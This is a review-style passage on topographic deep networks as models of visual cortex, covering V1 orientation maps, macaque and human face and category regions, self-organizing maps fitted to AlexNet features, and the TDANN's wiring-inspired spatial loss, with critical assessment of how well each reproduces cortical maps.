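# Topographic Deep Networks in Vision: Pinwheels, Face Patches and Whether Smoothness Losses Reproduce Cortical Maps

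## Orientation maps, face patches and how models are compared with them

A topographic deep network is a neural network whose artificial neurons, or units, have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex that affect their training or wiring. Researchers build such networks because neurons close together in the visual cortex of monkeys and people tend to respond to similar things, an arrangement that ordinary networks lack. In the first cortical stage, neighbouring neurons respond to edges of similar tilt, and in later stages they often respond to images of one category, such as faces. Since 2020 several groups have trained networks whose units form comparable patterns, mostly by adding a term to the training objective that rewards neighbouring units for behaving alike. Judging how closely these patterns resemble those in cortex requires knowing what neuroscientists have measured in brains,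 and how finely.

The cortex is a folded sheet of tissue a few millimetres thick. Neurons stacked through its depth, called a column, largely share their preferences, so preferences vary mainly along the surface. Visual signals enter the sheet at the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the brain. From there the ventral stream, the chain of areas that supports object recognition, runs forward through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT) in macaques. The probable human counterpart of IT is the ventral temporal cortex (VTC), on the underside of the brain.

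### Maps in V1

Each V1 neuron responds to a small part of the visual field, its receptive field, and neighbouring neurons have neighbouring receptive fields. The surface of V1 is therefore a distorted map of the visual field, an arrangement called retinotopy. The same surface also maps other properties of the neurons. Most V1 neurons respond best to an edge or stripe of a particular orientation, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered in cats in the late 1950s, and the preferred orientation changes gradually along the surface. Neurons also differ in the spatial frequency they prefer (how fine the stripes are, in cycles per degree of visual angle), in which eye drives them more strongly, and in their response to colour.

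An orientation map shows the preferred orientation at each point of the surface, usually as a colour. Over much of the map the colours run in bands, and the points where bands of all orientations meet are called pinwheels. Along a small circle around a pinwheel, the preferred orientation passes once through its whole range of 180 degrees, clockwise around some pinwheels and anticlockwise around others. In the Stanford news article *Neuroscientists use AI to simulate how the brain makes sense*, Ramachandran illustrates this with the second hand of a clock. As the hand sweeps round, neighbouring groups of neurons fire in turn. Preferred orientations repeat after a distance called the column spacing, which is less than a millimetre in macaques.

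The classic maps come from intrinsic-signal optical imaging. Active tissue reflects light slightly differently because its blood supply changes, so a camera over the exposed cortex can record the activity. In a study of macaque V1 and V2, *Orientation-Cue Invariant Population Responses to Contrast-Modulated and Phase-Reversed Contour Stimuli*, the camera took sixteen frames a second for eight seconds under red light. The experimenters averaged the frames from the third to the seventh second, subtracted a blank frame taken before the stimulus, divided the result by that blank frame, and typically averaged 32 or 64 trials.

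Such images give one response per pixel for each stimulus orientation. To get a single preferred orientation, researchers add the responses as arrows. If $r_k$ is a pixel's response to orientation $\theta_k$, then

$$R=\sum_k r_k\,e^{2i\theta_k},\qquad \theta_{\text{pref}}=\tfrac12\arg R .$$

The factor of 2 makes the arrows for 0° and 180°, which are the same stripe orientation, point the same way, and it makes equal responses to 0° and 90° cancel. *Spatiotemporal functional organization of excitatory synaptic inputs onto macaque V1 neurons* applies this formula to twelve orientations, but first blurs the images with a 166-micrometre filter to obtain pinwheel-like maps. Some of the smoothness in a published map therefore comes from the filter, and a model that matches that smoothness may be partly matching the filter's effect.

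Two-photon imaging can measure the activity of single neurons by using a laser to excite a fluorescent protein that brightens when calcium enters an active cell. In *Testing Hubel and Wiesel’s “ice-cube” model of functional maps at cellular resolution*, Zhang, Tang and Yu (2024) imaged an 850-by-850-micrometre square of cortex in each of five awake macaques. At 1.6 micrometres per pixel, they identified 9,967 probable neurons in all. Their cluster index is the average difference in preference between neurons at shuffled positions, divided by the average difference between neurons less than 50 micrometres apart, so 1 means no clustering. The median was 3.75 for orientation, 1.72 for eye preference and only 1.37 for spatial frequency.

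That last figure fits poorly with earlier work. Nauhaus, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Orthogonal micro-organization of orientation and spatial frequency in primate primary visual cortex*, also used two-photon imaging and found spatial frequency highly structured. They worked pixel by pixel, however, whereas Zhang and colleagues worked cell by cell, and the cell-based maps show weaker clusters and a narrower range of preferred frequencies. A network with an orderly spatial-frequency map therefore matches the 2012 data better than Zhang and colleagues' data.

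Colour has its own arrangement in V1. Chatterjee, Ohki and Reid (2021), in *Chromatic micromaps in primary visual cortex*, found that neurons responding to uniform coloured fields form clusters coinciding with the "blobs", spots that stain strongly for a metabolic enzyme. Each cluster contains smaller groups with distinct colour responses. *Cone opponent functional domains in primary visual cortex combine signals* reports hue pinwheels, based on both optical and two-photon imaging.

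### Face patches in macaque IT

Late in the ventral stream, the most conspicuous clusters are category-selective patches, which are contiguous groups of neurons that respond more to one category than to others. Experimenters usually find them with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In macaques, fMRI shows six face patches along the temporal lobe in each hemisphere. One is at the back (PL), two are in the middle (ML and MF) and three are towards the front (AF, AL and AM). The face patches connect strongly and specifically with each other, and electrical stimulation of the middle patches activates AL and AM.

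Freiwald and Tsao (2010), in *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, located the patches with fMRI in two monkeys and then recorded from cells in four of the patches with electrodes. The first test used 128 pictures from eight categories. In the middle patches, 97% of visually responsive cells were face-selective, compared with 86% in AL and 89% in AM. Most of the face-selective cells in the middle patches responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to other things, but faces suppressed 7% of the responsive cells there.

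A second test used 200 pictures, showing 25 people at eight head orientations each, and found qualitative differences between the patches. Cells in ML and MF responded to particular views, such as the left profile. Many cells in AL responded similarly to mirror-image views: 92 of 215 preferred profiles to frontal faces by at least two to one, and their response to the less preferred profile averaged 92% of their response to the other. Responses in AM depended little on head orientation, and some cells there responded to just one or two of the 25 people from almost every angle. The share of cells tuned to identity rose from 19% in the middle patches to 45% in AL and 73% in AM. Response latency rose in the same order (88, 104 and 124 milliseconds), which suggests that the signal passes through AL on its way to AM.

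Signals between face patches travel in both directions. In *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit*, researchers silenced patches one at a time or in pairs with the drug muscimol. The anterior patches lost responses that depended on the middle patches, and some of the middle patches' preference for faces came from the anterior ones. The patches also differ in their tissue. Oishi, Berezovskii and colleagues (2024), in *Inferotemporal face patches are histo-architectonically distinct*, scanned monkeys and later stained their brains. They found ML the most distinctive, particularly in its staining for the enzyme cytochrome oxidase. A model with a uniform cortical sheet has no equivalent of these tissue differences.

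How selective a patch appears depends on how selectivity is measured. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026), 54.5% of 310 ML cells and 51.6% of 153 AM cells passed a threshold of 0.2 on d′, which divides the difference between the mean responses to faces and objects by their variability. Freiwald and Tsao had used a ratio of mean responses, a different image set and different electrodes. Modellers who report that most units in a simulated patch are face-selective should therefore use the criterion that the experimenters applied to the cells.

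*Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer, very dense probe, the Neuropixels 1.0 NHP. It has 4,416 recording sites along a 45-millimetre shank, two every 20 micrometres, and reads 384 of them at once. In one session the team recorded 3,029 neurons by switching between five banks of sites. However, a shank samples tissue only along a line. The older Utah arrays cover an area, with up to 256 channels, but only near the surface and at a fixed depth, and two-photon imaging reaches few parts of the brain. Experimenters therefore have coarse fMRI maps of the whole of IT and fine-grained recordings along narrow electrode tracks, but no counterpart to the cell-by-cell picture of a square of V1.

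### Faces, bodies, places and words in human VTC

Human data come overwhelmingly from fMRI. For *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex*, Rosenke, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) scanned 19 adults with 2-millimetre voxels. A voxel that size spans more than one full cycle of a macaque's orientation columns, so such scans can reveal a face region but not a pinwheel. The team compared the response to each category with the mean response to all the others and drew each region's border by hand around points above a statistical threshold.

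Two neighbouring face regions lie on the fusiform gyrus, a long ridge on the brain's underside. Together they make up what many papers call the fusiform face area. A third face region lies further back, on the inferior occipital gyrus. The main place region lies towards the midline, in the collateral sulcus. The ventral body region lies on the other side of the face regions, in the occipitotemporal sulcus, and a region for written characters lies further back in the same sulcus. This layout recurs from person to person with some variation. All 19 participants had the collateral place region and the rear fusiform face region in at least one hemisphere, and 17 had the body region. The character region appeared on the left in 16 people and on the right in only five.

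These regions sit in consistent positions relative to the folds of the cortex. *The functional neuroanatomy of face perception* (Grill-Spector, Weiner and colleagues, 2018) reports that a disc one centimetre wide, placed at the front tip of a small groove in the right fusiform gyrus, covers about 80% of the face-selective voxels in the forward face region there. *Visuospatial computations vary by category and stream and continue to develop* (Yao, Choo and colleagues, 2025) mapped receptive fields voxel by voxel and found that those of the ventral face regions were concentrated in the central 5 degrees of vision, while those of place regions reached far into the periphery. Across the ventral temporal cortex as a whole, the outer side responds more to central vision and the area near the midline more to peripheral vision.

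Reading is only a few thousand years old and has been widespread for only a few centuries, so evolution cannot have prepared a brain region for it. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* notes that virtually all readers have a word-selective region and illiterate people lack one. Experience must therefore be able to create such a region, which is a large part of the case for models that grow patches by learning from images. Researchers still dispute whether category-selective regions are independent modules or parts of one shared code for all objects. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* addresses this question with a network that has no cortical sheet.

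### Units, layers and weight sharing

A deep network for vision is a stack of layers, each of which computes its values from the layer below. In a convolutional network, the usual type until recently, the first layer holds a bank of small filters. A filter is a grid of numbers, the weights, that covers a few pixels on a side. The network lays the filter over one spot of the image, multiplies weights by pixel values, adds up the products and sets negative results to zero. The result is the activity of one unit. The network then moves the filter along and repeats the sum with the same weights, which is why engineers call the scheme weight sharing. For filter $k$ at position $(x,y)$ of an image $I$ with colour channels $c$,

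$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{u,v,c} w_k(u,v,c)\,I(x+u,\,y+v,\,c)+b_k\Bigr),$$

where $b_k$ is an adjustable constant. Pooling then merges the outputs of nearby positions, and the next layer runs its own filters over what is left. Units in higher layers thus draw on ever larger parts of the image, as receptive fields do along the ventral stream. The last layers often drop the grid, and every unit there receives input from all units below. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a task loss, a number that is high when, for instance, the network assigns images to the wrong classes.

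A unit in a convolutional layer has three coordinates, $x$, $y$ and $k$. The first two make the layer retinotopic, since neighbouring positions process neighbouring parts of the image. The third, the filter number, is arbitrary. If filters 5 and 40 are swapped, along with the matching weights in the next layer, the network computes exactly the same output, so nothing in training pushes filters with similar orientation preferences towards adjacent numbers. An orientation map also requires the preference to change from place to place on the sheet, whereas weight sharing puts every filter at every image position. A layer with 64 filters on a grid of 56 by 56 positions has 200,704 units but only 64 distinct detectors.

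Modellers get around this in two ways. They can keep the filters, assign each unit a position on a cortical sheet and train for order there, or they can give up weight sharing and let every unit learn its own weights. In either case most of them minimise a sum of the form

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{spatial}},$$

where the spatial loss is low when nearby units are alike and the spatial weight $\alpha$ sets how much that counts.

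Ordinary networks also differ from the brain in ways that a cortical sheet does not fix. Grill-Spector and colleagues note that filter size is constant within a network layer, whereas receptive fields in every visual area grow with distance from the centre of gaze. They add that models often treat IT as a single stage, although human VTC contains more than ten visual regions.

### The wiring-cost hypothesis

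The idea behind most spatial losses is older than deep learning. Connections between neurons take up room and energy, so a brain that needs a given set of connections does well to keep them short. If $A_{ij}$ is 1 when neurons $i$ and $j$ have a connection and 0 otherwise, and $x_i$ is the position of neuron $i$, the task is to choose positions that minimise

$$L=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert .$$

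A V1 neuron has several properties (two coordinates in the visual field, orientation, preferred eye), but the cortical surface has only two dimensions. In *A dimension reduction framework for understanding cortical maps* (1990), Richard Durbin and Graeme Mitchison assumed that neurons with similar properties need to communicate. An efficient layout therefore folds the many-dimensional space of properties into this surface so that neurons with similar properties stay as close together as possible. Layouts computed this way look much like real orientation maps.

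In *Orientation preference patterns in mammalian visual cortex* (2001), Alexei Koulakov and Dmitri Chklovskii modelled how orientation maps depend on wiring. They fixed how many connections each neuron makes with others according to the difference between their preferred orientations, then searched for the layout that uses the least wire. This layout has no order if neurons connect equally with all orientations, but rules that favour similar orientations give ordered maps, some with pinwheels.

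A spatial loss that rewards similar activity in nearby units does not model connections. It can stand in for wiring cost only if neurons with similar activity are the ones that need to be connected. Ramachandran reports that the builders of the 2024 Stanford model concluded that maps probably keep the brain's wiring simple. That model constrains nearby units to respond alike, so the conclusion depends on that assumption about connections.

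Hubel and Wiesel drew a testable prediction from wiring economy. In their 1977 "ice-cube" model, orientation bands and eye-preference bands cross at right angles, so that a small piece of cortex holds every combination. Zhang and colleagues calculated the crossing angles cell by cell and found them spread almost evenly. When they used blurred pixel maps, as earlier studies had, the average angle was 87.6 degrees, but the circular variance was 0.93, where 1 means no preferred angle. They see the even spread as a compromise among several maps that avoids parallel bands, the most wasteful arrangement. This explanation is still consistent with wiring economy, but it makes a much weaker prediction than the ice-cube model.

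### Responses, spatial statistics and layout

"The model matches the brain" can refer to three different achievements, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Models are also compared with cortex by their responses. The usual test fits each recorded neuron as a weighted sum of unit activities, $r=\mathbf c\cdot\mathbf f$, on some images and then predicts its response to others. Experimenters compare the score with the noise ceiling, the best score possible given the noise in the recordings. The test does not use the units' positions, and networks without topography do well on it. When Shi and colleagues fitted face cells separately on faces and on other objects, the two sets of weights were uncorrelated. The weights agreed shortly after the image appeared, but about 100 milliseconds after it appeared, those for faces reversed direction along the main dimensions. Units in a feedforward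 network have fixed weights and do not reproduce this change, but the network can still score well on the average response.

A model can also share the cortex's spatial statistics, including how fast similarity falls off with distance, how many pinwheels there are for a given column spacing, and how many face patches form and how large they are. Zhang's cluster index is one of these statistics, and computing it on a model's sheet requires the modeller to choose how many micrometres separate two units. Statistics that depend on this choice, such as patch size, are weaker evidence than those that do not, such as the number of pinwheels per squared column spacing.

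The strictest standard requires a model to reproduce the cortical layout with each region in the same place, so that face regions lie between place and body regions and the word region is mostly on the left. For V1, this standard makes sense only for retinotopy, since individual pinwheels fall in different places in every animal. It is a fair test for VTC, because the layout is similar across people, to a degree that Rosenke's atlas measures. It is harder to apply between species. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* recounts that some researchers pair the macaque's ML with the human occipital face area, and others with the rear part of the fusiform face area.

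Smoothness alone can hardly produce this kind of match. A spatial loss that depends only on the distances between units does not change when the whole sheet is rotated or reflected, so something else, such as each unit's retinotopic position or the order in which the network learns categories, must determine where each patch goes.

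## Self-organizing maps fitted to a trained network's features

Modellers can add a cortical sheet to a trained network. They record the network's response to each image as a list of numbers, then arrange units on a grid so that neighbouring units represent similar responses. They usually do this with a self-organizing map. Kohonen (1982), in *Self-Organized Formation of Topologically Correct Feature Maps*, showed in simulations that the responses of a simple network of adaptive elements can acquire the same order as the events that drive them.

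### Kohonen's algorithm

Each unit $i$ has a fixed place on the grid and a tuning vector $m_i$, a list of numbers as long as the input. At every training step the algorithm takes one input $x$ and finds the winner $c$, the unit whose tuning vector lies closest to $x$. It then moves the winner and its neighbours on the grid some of the way towards the input:

$$c=\arg\min_i\lVert x-m_i\rVert,\qquad m_i\leftarrow m_i+h_{ci}\,(x-m_i),\qquad h_{ci}=\alpha\,\exp\Bigl(-\frac{d_{ci}^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

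Here $d_{ci}$ is the distance on the grid between unit $i$ and the winner, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. The winner is the unit most similar to the input in feature space, and how far the other units move depends on their distance from it on the grid.

Take four units in a row, one step apart, with two features each. Let the input be $(4,4)$, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$.

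| Unit | Tuning before | Distance to input | $h_{ci}$ | Tuning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 5.66 | 0.303 | (1.21, 1.21) |
| 2 (winner) | (2, 4) | 2.00 | 0.500 | (3.00, 4.00) |
| 3 | (8, 2) | 4.47 | 0.303 | (6.79, 2.61) |
| 4 | (0, 6) | 4.47 | 0.068 | (0.27, 5.86) |

Units 3 and 4 start equally far from the input, but unit 3 moves 1.36 towards it and unit 4 only 0.30, because unit 3 is next to the winner. The step also makes neighbours more alike. The distance between the tuning vectors of units 1 and 2 falls from 4.47 to 3.31, and the distance between those of units 2 and 3 falls from 6.32 to 4.04.

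The neighbourhood shrinks during training. In *Essentials of the self-organizing map* (2013), Kohonen advises starting with $\sigma$ at about half the diameter of the grid, so that each input moves a large region of units and the map acquires its overall order. Over roughly the first thousand steps, $\sigma$ falls to a fraction of that, and the units then settle into finer differences. In the example, halving $\sigma$ to 0.5 would cut the pull on units 1 and 3 from 0.303 to 0.068. At zero, only the winner would move and nothing would keep neighbouring units similarly tuned, so Kohonen warns against letting $\sigma$ fall below about half the grid spacing.

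The algorithm has no explicit spatial loss. Kohonen notes that nobody had derived the original step-by-step rule from a quantity that it minimises, which complicates any claim that it models minimal wiring. Stephen Luttrell had shown that the rule approximates descent on a particular function, and Mitchison (1995), in *A Type of Duality Between Self-Organizing Maps and Minimal Wiring*, partly linked the rule to wiring by generalising that function so that it can measure wire length. A self-organizing map is therefore at best an approximate wiring model, and it has no connections between its units whose length could be measured.

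### Animacy, size, faces and scenes on the map

Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, fitted such a map to AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They passed 50,000 photographs through the network and recorded the activations of the 4,096 units in its second-to-last layer, making each photograph a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Their map had 400 units on a 20-by-20 grid. It began as a flat sheet across the first two principal components, the two directions in which the points vary most, and training bent it to follow the points. Training went through all the photographs 100 times, with $\alpha$ starting at 0.3 and $\sigma$ at 10 grid steps.

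Each unit of the finished map responds to a new picture with a weighted sum of the picture's feature values, using its tuning vector as the weights. Doshi and Konkle could therefore test the map with the same pictures that researchers show to people in brain scanners.

With pictures of 120 animals and 120 inanimate objects, the map split into large zones responding more strongly to one or the other. When the same pictures were regrouped by real-world size (a mug is small, a table big), zones for big and small things appeared too. Neither pattern appeared in maps fitted to the same layer of an untrained AlexNet or to raw pixels, or in a map whose units were tuned at random. Since the pixel and untrained-network maps used the same smoothing rule, smoothness alone cannot have produced these zones. Much of the effect comes from the features AlexNet learned in training.

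The zones do not require a concept of an animal. Doshi and Konkle also used "texforms", scrambled pictures that keep an object's local texture and rough form but that viewers cannot recognise. The animacy map for texforms correlated at 0.93 with the map for the intact pictures, and the size map at 0.85. Human cortex also shows similar large-scale patterns for both kinds of picture.

Selectivity for faces and scenes was measured by computing d′ at every unit, using 30 pictures from each of eight categories. Units with high d′ for faces and units with high d′ for scenes clustered in different parts of the sheet. The most face-selective unit responded more strongly to every face picture than to any other picture, and the most scene-selective unit did the same for buildings. Both units kept their preference on a second set of 400 colour pictures.

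The clusters also lay where cortical anatomy would suggest, with faces in the animal zone and scenes in the object zone. Doshi and Konkle measured this by ranking the units by selectivity and tracking how quickly each zone filled up as they went down the ranking. On this measure, 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. On the two picture sets, faces scored 0.88 and 0.73 in the animal zone, and scenes scored 0.75 and 0.65 in the object zone. The significance test compared these scores with those from maps with shuffled selectivity values. This baseline is lenient because shuffling also destroys smoothness, and two unrelated smooth maps on a small grid overlap by chance more often than scrambled ones do.

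The main patterns also appeared with two to three times as many units, and with AlexNets trained on another image collection or by self-supervised learning, which uses no category labels. They were less clear in the self-supervised versions.

### Cortical features that did not appear

Konkle and Alfonso Caramazza reported in 2013 that human cortex has three kinds of zone, for big objects, small objects and animals of any size. The self-organizing map has four, because it separates big animals from small ones. On the map, animacy changes from bottom to top and size from left to right, whereas in cortex both change mainly from the midline outwards. Doshi and Konkle found the same four-way split in AlexNet's features before any mapping, so the self-organizing map did not introduce it.

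Newer brain data make this mismatch look smaller. Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026), in *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, analysed three people's fMRI responses to 8,640 natural images. The fusiform face area and a body area on the side of the brain responded more strongly to larger animals than to smaller ones, and the supposed small-object zone between them responded most to small animals. Cortex therefore separates all four groups to some extent, though still not along two perpendicular axes.

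The same study weakens animacy and size as tests of a model. Stoinski and colleagues mapped 15 object properties, including heaviness, naturalness and whether a thing can move. All 15 gave smoother maps than shuffled ratings did, and animacy and size did not stand out. If a model produces a broad animacy gradient, many correlated properties could show a similar one.

Unlike human VTC, the map has no strongly localised body region. When Doshi and Konkle left faces out of the comparison, body-preferring units did emerge, but in the same place as the face units. Training AlexNet on the other image collection, which has fewer animal categories, did not produce a body region either. The map also has a compact cluster for cars, and to some extent one for cats, whereas brain imaging has found no highly selective region for cars.

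### Four components and a fixed neighbourhood

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had already produced a similar map from far less information in *Principles governing the topological organization of object selectivities in ventral temporal cortex*. (This Zhang is not the one who led the two-photon study of V1.) They took AlexNet's final layer, with one value for each of the 1,000 categories, and reduced it to its first four principal components, which kept 47% of the variance. Their sheet was much finer, at 200 by 200 units.

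They also kept the neighbourhood size fixed, whereas Kohonen's algorithm shrinks it during training. Anatomical data suggested that axons and dendrites in the human temporal lobe spread sideways by at most about 2.7 millimetres. When the researchers fitted the grid to a template of human VTC, an area of that reach covered between 533 and 570 units. They therefore set $\sigma$ to 6.2, which makes the neighbourhood function exceed a tenth of its peak over 553 units.

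The resulting sheet had two face regions, with body regions on their outer side and place regions next to them. Boundaries for animacy, real-world size and central versus peripheral vision fell along the groove that marks them in human VTC. However, the team judged these matches by eye, after rotating the sheet to the angle that best aligned its face regions with the human ones. Because this alignment set the position of the face regions, only the arrangement of everything else around them tests the model.

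A second comparison used 51 objects and recordings from 482 neurons in macaque IT. It measured how similar the response patterns to each pair of objects were, once in the model and once in the monkey. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.63. Within the face-selective part of the model the correlation was 0.76, but only ten of the recorded neurons came from face patches. Like other comparisons of responses, these scores don't depend on the units' positions.

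The most informative experiment varied the neighbourhood width $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 10. At the smallest values, neighbouring units had unrelated preferences. As $\sigma$ grew, many pinwheels formed (here, points around which all directions in the plane of the first two components meet), and at the largest values the whole sheet became one pinwheel. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the wiring span determines the layout of VTC. Their results show that neighbourhood width controls how often the map repeats, but their conclusion about VTC also depends on the conversion from millimetres to grid units, and on the assumption that a neighbourhood that does not shrink during training can represent the reach of a neuron's branches.

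They also argue that their model makes several other explanations unnecessary, including knowledge about objects and the habit of seeing certain things together, since AlexNet's training included neither. But AlexNet learned from category labels supplied by people, so it could have acquired knowledge about objects from them. Doshi and Konkle's self-supervised networks are better evidence on this point.

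The two maps differ for bodies. Zhang's team compared each of four categories with the other three, used a lenient threshold, and computed a unit's response as the inverse of its distance from the input. Doshi and Konkle compared eight categories and computed responses as a weighted sum. They acknowledge that such choices lead to some of the differences between models of this type.

### One object space or separate modules

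Both teams conclude that the visual system uses one set of features to tell all objects apart, and that cortex lays out this "object space" smoothly. Pictures of faces resemble each other and differ from most other pictures, so on this view they occupy one part of the space and excite one patch of the sheet. A face region would then not need to be specified separately.

Evidence from monkeys supports the idea. In 2020 Pinglei Bao, Doris Tsao and colleagues proposed that macaque IT is a coarse map of two principal components of an AlexNet layer. One component separates animate from inanimate things, and the other separates "stubby" from "spiky" shapes. The scheme predicted the tuning of uncharted stretches of cortex. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (2025) applies it to tree shrews, small relatives of the primates, whose cells also prefer different sectors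 of this space, including the sector for faces.

The evidence in people is more mixed. Bao's pictures confounded shape with category, because the faces were all stubby and the bodies mostly spiky. Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers (2025), in *Mapping object space dimensions*, describe an fMRI study that separated the two and found strong signals for category and animacy but little for stubbiness. They then showed the same pictures to 20 people while recording their brains' electrical activity. Information about stubbiness came earlier, faded faster and was weaker than information about category, but it became the strongest signal when they showed only silhouettes. The axes of object space thus depend partly on the pictures and on when the response is measured, which a fixed two-dimensional scheme does not capture.

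Defenders of separate modules hold that evolution or development sets aside areas of cortex for faces, bodies and places, each with its own machinery. The missing car region supports this view, because if image statistics alone produced category regions, cortex should have regions for other distinctive categories, as the self-organizing map does. Food selectivity is another difficult case. According to *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, people have two food-selective clusters, and computational models of topography only partly capture their arrangement. Advocates of a single object space can answer that AlexNet's features are the wrong ones, and that better features would put the regions in the right places. This is reasonable, but nobody can test it until someone finds those features.

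Evidence from outside vision is harder for the self-organizing map account to explain. Doshi and Konkle cite work showing that category regions have distinct long-range connections beyond the visual system, and that people blind from birth show category-related activity in the same places. Visual experience cannot explain the results in blind people. Modules also better fit the macaque findings that face patches are linked to one another, that ML has distinct tissue, and that face cells use separate feature weights for faces and other objects.

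The self-organizing maps show that a sharply selective cluster need not reflect specialised machinery. Doshi and Konkle claim only that their account is plausible. A cortex with modules specified in advance could look much the same in a scanner. A mixed account is also possible, in which long-range connections fix where the face region goes while learning determines what its neurons prefer.

### Frozen features

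In both studies AlexNet's weights stay fixed while the map learns, so the map can only display distinctions that AlexNet has already learned. This makes it useful for inspecting networks. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (2026), for instance, fits self-organizing maps to layers that resemble primary sensory areas and obtains orderly maps for vision, touch and hearing. Self-organizing maps also served as comparison models for V1 and VTC in the work on the 2024 Stanford model.

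Fitting a map after training also leaves some questions unanswered. Doshi and Konkle present their map as an account of what a good layout looks like, not as a model of how cortex develops. It covers only one layer, so it does not model a series of areas or the connections between face patches. AlexNet computes the same responses with or without the map, so the map cannot show whether a network that had to keep similar units together would learn fewer distinct features, recognise objects less accurately or predict neural responses better.

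## Face patches from a penalty on wiring: two early models

To test whether pressure towards an orderly layout changes what a network learns, modellers have to train the features and the layout together. Two groups did this for the late ventral stream, one in 2020 and one in 2022, and both justified the layout as a way to keep wiring short.

Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2025), in *Retinotopic scaffolding of high-level vision*, estimate that if each of 100 billion neurons sent a thin axon to every other, the axons would fill a sphere about 8.6 kilometres in radius. If each neuron instead had a realistic 10,000 connections to neurons picked at random, the brain would still be several metres across.

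### The 2020 TDANN: correlation in place of wire

Lee, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Topographic deep artificial neural networks reproduce the hallmarks of the primate inferior*, presented a topographic deep artificial neural network, or TDANN. (The 2024 Stanford model is also called a TDANN, but it uses a different spatial loss.) The 2020 model is based on AlexNet, whose last two layers before the output, fc6 and fc7, stand for the central and anterior parts of macaque IT. Each of these two layers has its own sheet, 10 millimetres on a side, and each unit gets a random position on it before training. The earlier layers have no sheet.

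The spatial loss depends on how similarly units respond and how far apart they are, not on the connections between them. Lee and DiCarlo (2019), in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography in primate*, a short paper on the first version, reason that neurons with more similar responses should be closer together to keep the wiring short. They plotted the correlation between pairs of neurons recorded in macaque IT against the distance between them and fitted a falling curve. During training, the loss penalizes the network when its own pairs of units depart from this curve, as when neighbouring units have unrelated responses or distant units respond alike. The 2024 model dropped this absolute target, which had failed to order the early layers.

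Training minimises this penalty together with AlexNet's usual classification error on the ImageNet photographs. Faces are not one of the 1,000 categories, although many of the photographs show people.

### What matched the macaque face patches

Lee and DiCarlo applied the rule to fc6 alone and trained ten networks from different random starting weights. They measured each unit's preference for faces over other objects with d′, as an earlier study of the macaque middle face patches had done. Face-selective units formed clusters. To compare cluster sizes, they divided the sheet into half-millimetre squares and computed each square's "purity", the percentage of its units that were face-selective. They took the purest square as the centre of the cluster and plotted how purity fell with distance from it. The curve resembled the one from the middle face patches.

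This is the most concrete of the model's matches, but it is weaker than it looks. Purity has to fall away from the centre in any map, because the centre is defined as the purest square. Only the rate of the fall is informative, and that depends on how many millimetres the modellers assign to the sheet. The loss also includes a distance scale from macaque IT, so some agreement in cluster size was built in. Finally, the resolution is coarse. If the 4,096 units of fc6 lie on a 10-millimetre sheet, each half-millimetre square holds about ten units, so purity in a single network changes in steps of about ten percentage points.

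Lee and colleagues report four hallmarks of the macaque face network in the full model: face-selective units, clusters that quantitatively match the face patches, connections between the clusters in the two layers, and viewpoint tolerance that increases from one layer to the next. The last two are weaker evidence for the effect of the spatial loss than the clusters are. Face units in fc6 are the obvious source of information about faces for those in fc7, whether or not either group is clustered. A network trained to recognise objects from many angles would probably also gain some viewpoint tolerance if its units were not arranged on a sheet.

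The hallmarks appeared after a range of naturalistic visual experience but not after highly unnatural training. Since the correlation rule favours order whatever the images are, this is good evidence that smoothness alone does not produce a face network. The control cannot show when the experience has to occur, because training a network does not separate evolution from childhood. In a doctoral thesis on the same model, *Topographic deep artificial neural network as a model of primate ventral visual*, Lee allows that the pressure to save wire could act over evolutionary time, after birth, or both.

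Nothing in the loss refers to faces, so the same networks should contain other clusters. Jozwik, Lee and colleagues (2023) looked for them in *First Steps in Using Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Network Models to Generate*. They treated ten trained TDANNs as ten subjects and showed them more than 26,000 photographs of objects and 1,700 of faces. They then rotated and rescaled each network's responses into a common space, a method neuroscientists use to align brain responses across people. Sorting units by their responses in that space gave eleven groups.

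Face-selective units clustered on the sheet in all ten networks and mostly belonged to one of the groups. That group's nearest neighbours responded most to rocks and to animal bodies. Other groups seemed to prefer scenes, white objects, grassy texture, sandy texture or clutter, and two were hard to describe. Jozwik and colleagues propose the groups as predictions that fMRI could test by looking for similar clusters in people. A body region next to the face region would fit human VTC fairly well, but a rock region would be surprising.

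They estimate that the ten networks share 65.3% of their functional variance, but that figure is the percentage by which alignment reduced the error between networks. The error before alignment need not equal the total variance, so the shared fraction may differ from 65.3%.

### Predictions of neurons and behaviour

A spatial loss changes both the positions of units and what they respond to, so it could make a network a better or worse model of single neurons. Jozwik, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Are Topographic Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Better Models of the Ventral Visual*, tested this by training three networks at each of five spatial weights (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40). The neural data came from 168 recording sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys shown 2,560 pictures of objects pasted onto natural backgrounds. The researchers predicted each site's responses with the usual weighted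 sums of fc7 units.

Networks with the spatial loss predicted the sites slightly better than ordinary AlexNet did. The score peaked when the loss had a weight of 20 or 30 and dropped at 40. The differences were statistically significant, but the test accounted only for variation across three random starts per setting, not for how the result would vary with other neurons or pictures.

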